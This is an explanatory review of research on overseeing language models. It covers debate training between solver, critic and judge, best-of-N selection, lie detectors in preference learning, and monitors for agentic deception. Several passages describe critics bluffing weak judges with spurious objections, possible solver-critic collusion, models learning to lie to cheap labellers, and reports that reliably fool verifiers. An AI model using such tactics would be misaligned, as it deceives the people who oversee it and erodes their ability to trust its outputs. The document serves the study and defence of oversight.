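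Kenton and colleagues also trained a critic with access to the correct answers. It learned to classify solutions accurately, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The critic was evidently better at classifying solutions than at persuading this judge, so a more capable critic might add little unless the judge also improves.

Training also overrode an instruction to give wrong answers. The solver followed the instruction at first, then learned to ignore it and reached about the same peak accuracy as before. This is a mild test, as the researchers say, because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. A model that had learned its own reasons to deceive the judge might behave differently, and the researchers acknowledge that a solver and critic that were already misaligned could collude to fool the judge.

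### When accuracy rises but verdicts get worse

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) had earlier reported that training debaters this way made judges more accurate, but it used an easier setting, in which debaters argued for assigned answers about a text. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the solver chose its own answer and the judge could see the whole problem.

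An experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) was much closer in design, but Kenton and colleagues note that its critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. The solver and critic were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the judge was usually the weaker Llama 3.1 8B, and the problems came from MATH, an easier set of competition questions. The solver became more accurate throughout training, but the judge's false-alarm rate rose as it rejected more and more correct solutions.

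These two results are compatible because the solver learns from the difference between the rewards for right and wrong solutions. Suppose the judge first passes 95% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones, so J is 0.65. A harsh critic then cuts these shares to 20% and 5%, which lowers J to 0.15. If most solutions are right, most of the judge's verdicts are now wrong. But a right solution is still four times as likely as a wrong one to earn a reward, so the judge can still train the solver. Its verdicts would be of little use for checking finished answers.

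Kenton and colleagues suggest that the results differ because Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of the problems before training, and the judge could already assess most of the solutions. This may have made matters worse, since a critic facing mostly correct solutions can win only by getting some of them rejected. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the critic also came to dominate in Kenton and colleagues' own preliminary runs on hard problems.

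Critique length is a more likely explanation. Wells and colleagues allowed up to 768 tokens a turn, several times the longest critique that Kenton and colleagues permitted. The judge's strength probably mattered too. False alarms rose more slowly when Wells and colleagues used a judge as capable as the debaters, and Kenton and colleagues' critic bluffed most against the weakened judge. Speaking last gives the critic an advantage, but it can't explain the difference, because the critic also spoke last in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment. Nobody has yet varied these conditions one at a time in the same experiment.

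### Choosing the best of many answers

Gould and colleagues (2026), at the research group Arcadia Alignment, studied optimization against a judge using best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the procedure keeps the one the judge scores highest. This involves no training, but like training, it favours answers the judge scores highly. If 1% of a model's answers are exploits that always get the highest score, choosing the best of 20 raises their share of the selected answers to 18%.

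Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote solutions, critiques and replies for 28 questions from programming contests (LiveCodeBench), visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) and formal proofs (miniF2F). Weaker models judged them. Selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised accuracy by about 20 points on the puzzles but lowered it on the programs, even as the judge's confidence rose. Adding a critic reversed that fall. Adding a reply from the solver raised accuracy further on programs and puzzles but lowered it on proofs.

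Selecting the most damaging critique instead of an ordinary one barely changed accuracy. According to a follow-up comment on the study, averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped much more than picking the strongest. Most of the benefit in these experiments came from having critiques at all. Strong critiques did help on some programs by finding an input that made the program fail, and the sample was too small to rule out a modest overall benefit.

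Kenton and colleagues concluded the opposite, that the critic must learn alongside the solver, because a frozen critic did no better than no critic in their preliminary runs. The results may differ because best-of-20 selection gives the solver little chance to adapt. If a model produces some exploit once in a million answers, choosing the best of 20 raises its share to at most 20 in a million, but training can keep reinforcing it until it is common. Gould and colleagues suggest that an adaptive critic may become necessary only once the solver has learned what a fixed critic misses. They also point out that selection within each question can't reveal tactics that work across many questions, and those were the tactics that Kenton and colleagues observed.

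Kenton and colleagues used frozen critics from outside the training setup and give few details about them. A more direct test would train the same solver in two separate runs with the same judge, one against a frozen copy of the critic and one against a learning critic, and measure both error rates throughout.

### Lie detectors in preference learning

A developer can also use a detector to decide which answers need an expert. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues at the research organization FAR.AI tested this in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026). Preference learning trains a model on judgments about which of two answers is better. If a cheap labeller sometimes prefers a convincing lie, the model learns to lie. In their method, a simple classifier reads the model's internal activity and flags answers that look deceptive. An expert labels those, and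 the cheap labeller does the rest.

The researchers set the detector to catch 99% of deceptive answers in the training data. After training, undetected deception was 34% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 14% for one with 405 billion. Larger models distinguish honest from deceptive answers more clearly in their internal activity, so their deception is easier to detect. They could also have been better at exploiting the cheap labeller's mistakes, but undetected deception was still lower in the larger model. The trend was similar for Qwen models, though noisier when the detector caught a smaller share of lies.

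These figures also show how far a detection rate can fall. If the detector still caught 99% of lies after training, at most 1% of answers could be undetected lies, even if every answer were a lie. Since 14% were undetected lies, its detection rate had dropped to 86% or less, and to 66% or less for the smallest model. Some of this drop may be because the training data was prewritten text, while the trained model wrote its own answers. The final stage of training did not directly use the detector's verdicts, which should have reduced the pressure to evade the detector.

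The false-alarm rate determined whether the method was practical. The table gives this rate for detectors set to catch 90% of deceptive answers. The other datasets were MASK and TrueFalseFacts, which also contain labelled truths and lies.

| Detector trained on | False alarms, Llama 70B | J | False alarms, Qwen 32B | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same task | 0.3% | 0.90 | 1.9% | 0.88 |
| Other datasets | 3.7% to 14% | 0.76 to 0.86 | 43% to 67% | 0.23 to 0.47 |

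The expert would have to read 30 of every 10,000 honest answers in the best case and 6,700 in the worst. The detectors trained on other data allowed about as little undetected deception as those trained on the same task, so a developer who measured only missed lies would see no problem.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried rejecting every flagged answer instead of sending it to an expert. This worked about as well as expert review when false alarms were rare. The two methods treat the lies that the detector catches almost identically. They differ mainly when it flags an honest answer, which an expert would clear but automatic rejection penalizes. This difference hardly matters at a false-alarm rate of 0.3%. At 67%, the model would lose its reward for two thirds of its honest answers and nine tenths of its lies, so it would have much less reason to be honest. Rejection can therefore replace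 expert review only if the developer has measured a low false-alarm rate on the kind of answers the model will produce in training. Training the detector on the model's own answers helps, because a detector trained on other models' text flagged more than half of an 8-billion-parameter model's honest answers when set to catch most lies.

The lies in this experiment always contradicted something in the conversation, so a monitor that only read the text could have spotted them easily, and the researchers expect it would do better than their detectors. Reading a model's internal activity would be more valuable when the text contains no evidence of a lie, but they didn't test that case.

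### Tasks without checkable answers

Kenton and colleagues chose mathematics because they could measure the judge's errors, but debate training would be most useful in fields where those errors can't be measured. They warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a persuasive one when there is no objective answer. A critic's bluffs might also be harder to expose.

Mathematics was harder for the judge in one respect, because only the final answer counted and a bad step didn't settle whether that answer was right. When the reasoning also counts, a critic who finds one real flaw gives the judge a reason to reject the work. Debate might therefore work better on written proofs than on these problems, but it might still fail on questions of taste.

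A toy experiment suggests that the outcome depends on the kind of mistake the judge makes. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* trained Llama 2 7B to give clues in a word game, where a good clue points to some words on the board and away from others. A negligent overseer ignored two of the four words to avoid, while a biased overseer considered all four but gave two of them too little weight. Some models received an extra reward for fooling the overseer. The table gives the share of games in which the overseer's assessment was accurate after training, first without the extra reward and then with it.

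| Overseer | Clue alone | Clue with critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent | 43%, 25% | 91%, 91% |
| Biased | 41%, 22% | 72%, 65% |

Critiques fully corrected for negligence, because a critic could point out the word the overseer had ignored. They couldn't correct the bias, because the overseer gave that word too little weight even when told about it. Both flaws were built into the experiment, so it can't show how common either is in real judges. But many disagreements about open-ended work resemble the bias case, since both sides may know the relevant facts and weigh them differently.

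Training has reduced deception on some tasks other than mathematics. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small models on role-play, web search and online shopping. A monitor read the agent's whole record and reported any deception, and a fixed verifier checked the report. Unlike Kenton and colleagues' critic, the monitor lost reward for inventing an accusation, which should discourage bluffing. The method reduced deception in role-play by 26% more than the best alternative.

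The paper also proves a version of the deterrence condition, which says that an agent no longer benefits from deception if the expected penalty exceeds the agent's gain. The verifier gives the monitor c for correctly exposing deception, zero for correctly reporting none, and −c for anything else. A correct report therefore scores at least c more than an incorrect one. If the verifier's average score for any report is off by less than c/2, correct reports still score higher, and the monitor still has a reason to be honest. But the error must stay below c/2 for every report, not just on average across reports. A single kind of report that reliably fools the verifier would break the guarantee, and training tends to produce such reports.

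On tasks without known answers, Kenton and colleagues suggest estimating accuracy with a stronger judge that is kept out of training. This could reveal tactics that fool only the weaker judge, but both judges may miss the same errors. Experts could instead label a random sample of the model's current answers at several points during training, but they would need to label more answers as the model improves. A detection rate near 50%, estimated from 50 wrong answers, has a margin of error of about 14 points. If only 5% of answers are wrong, finding 50 of them takes about 1,000 labels each time.
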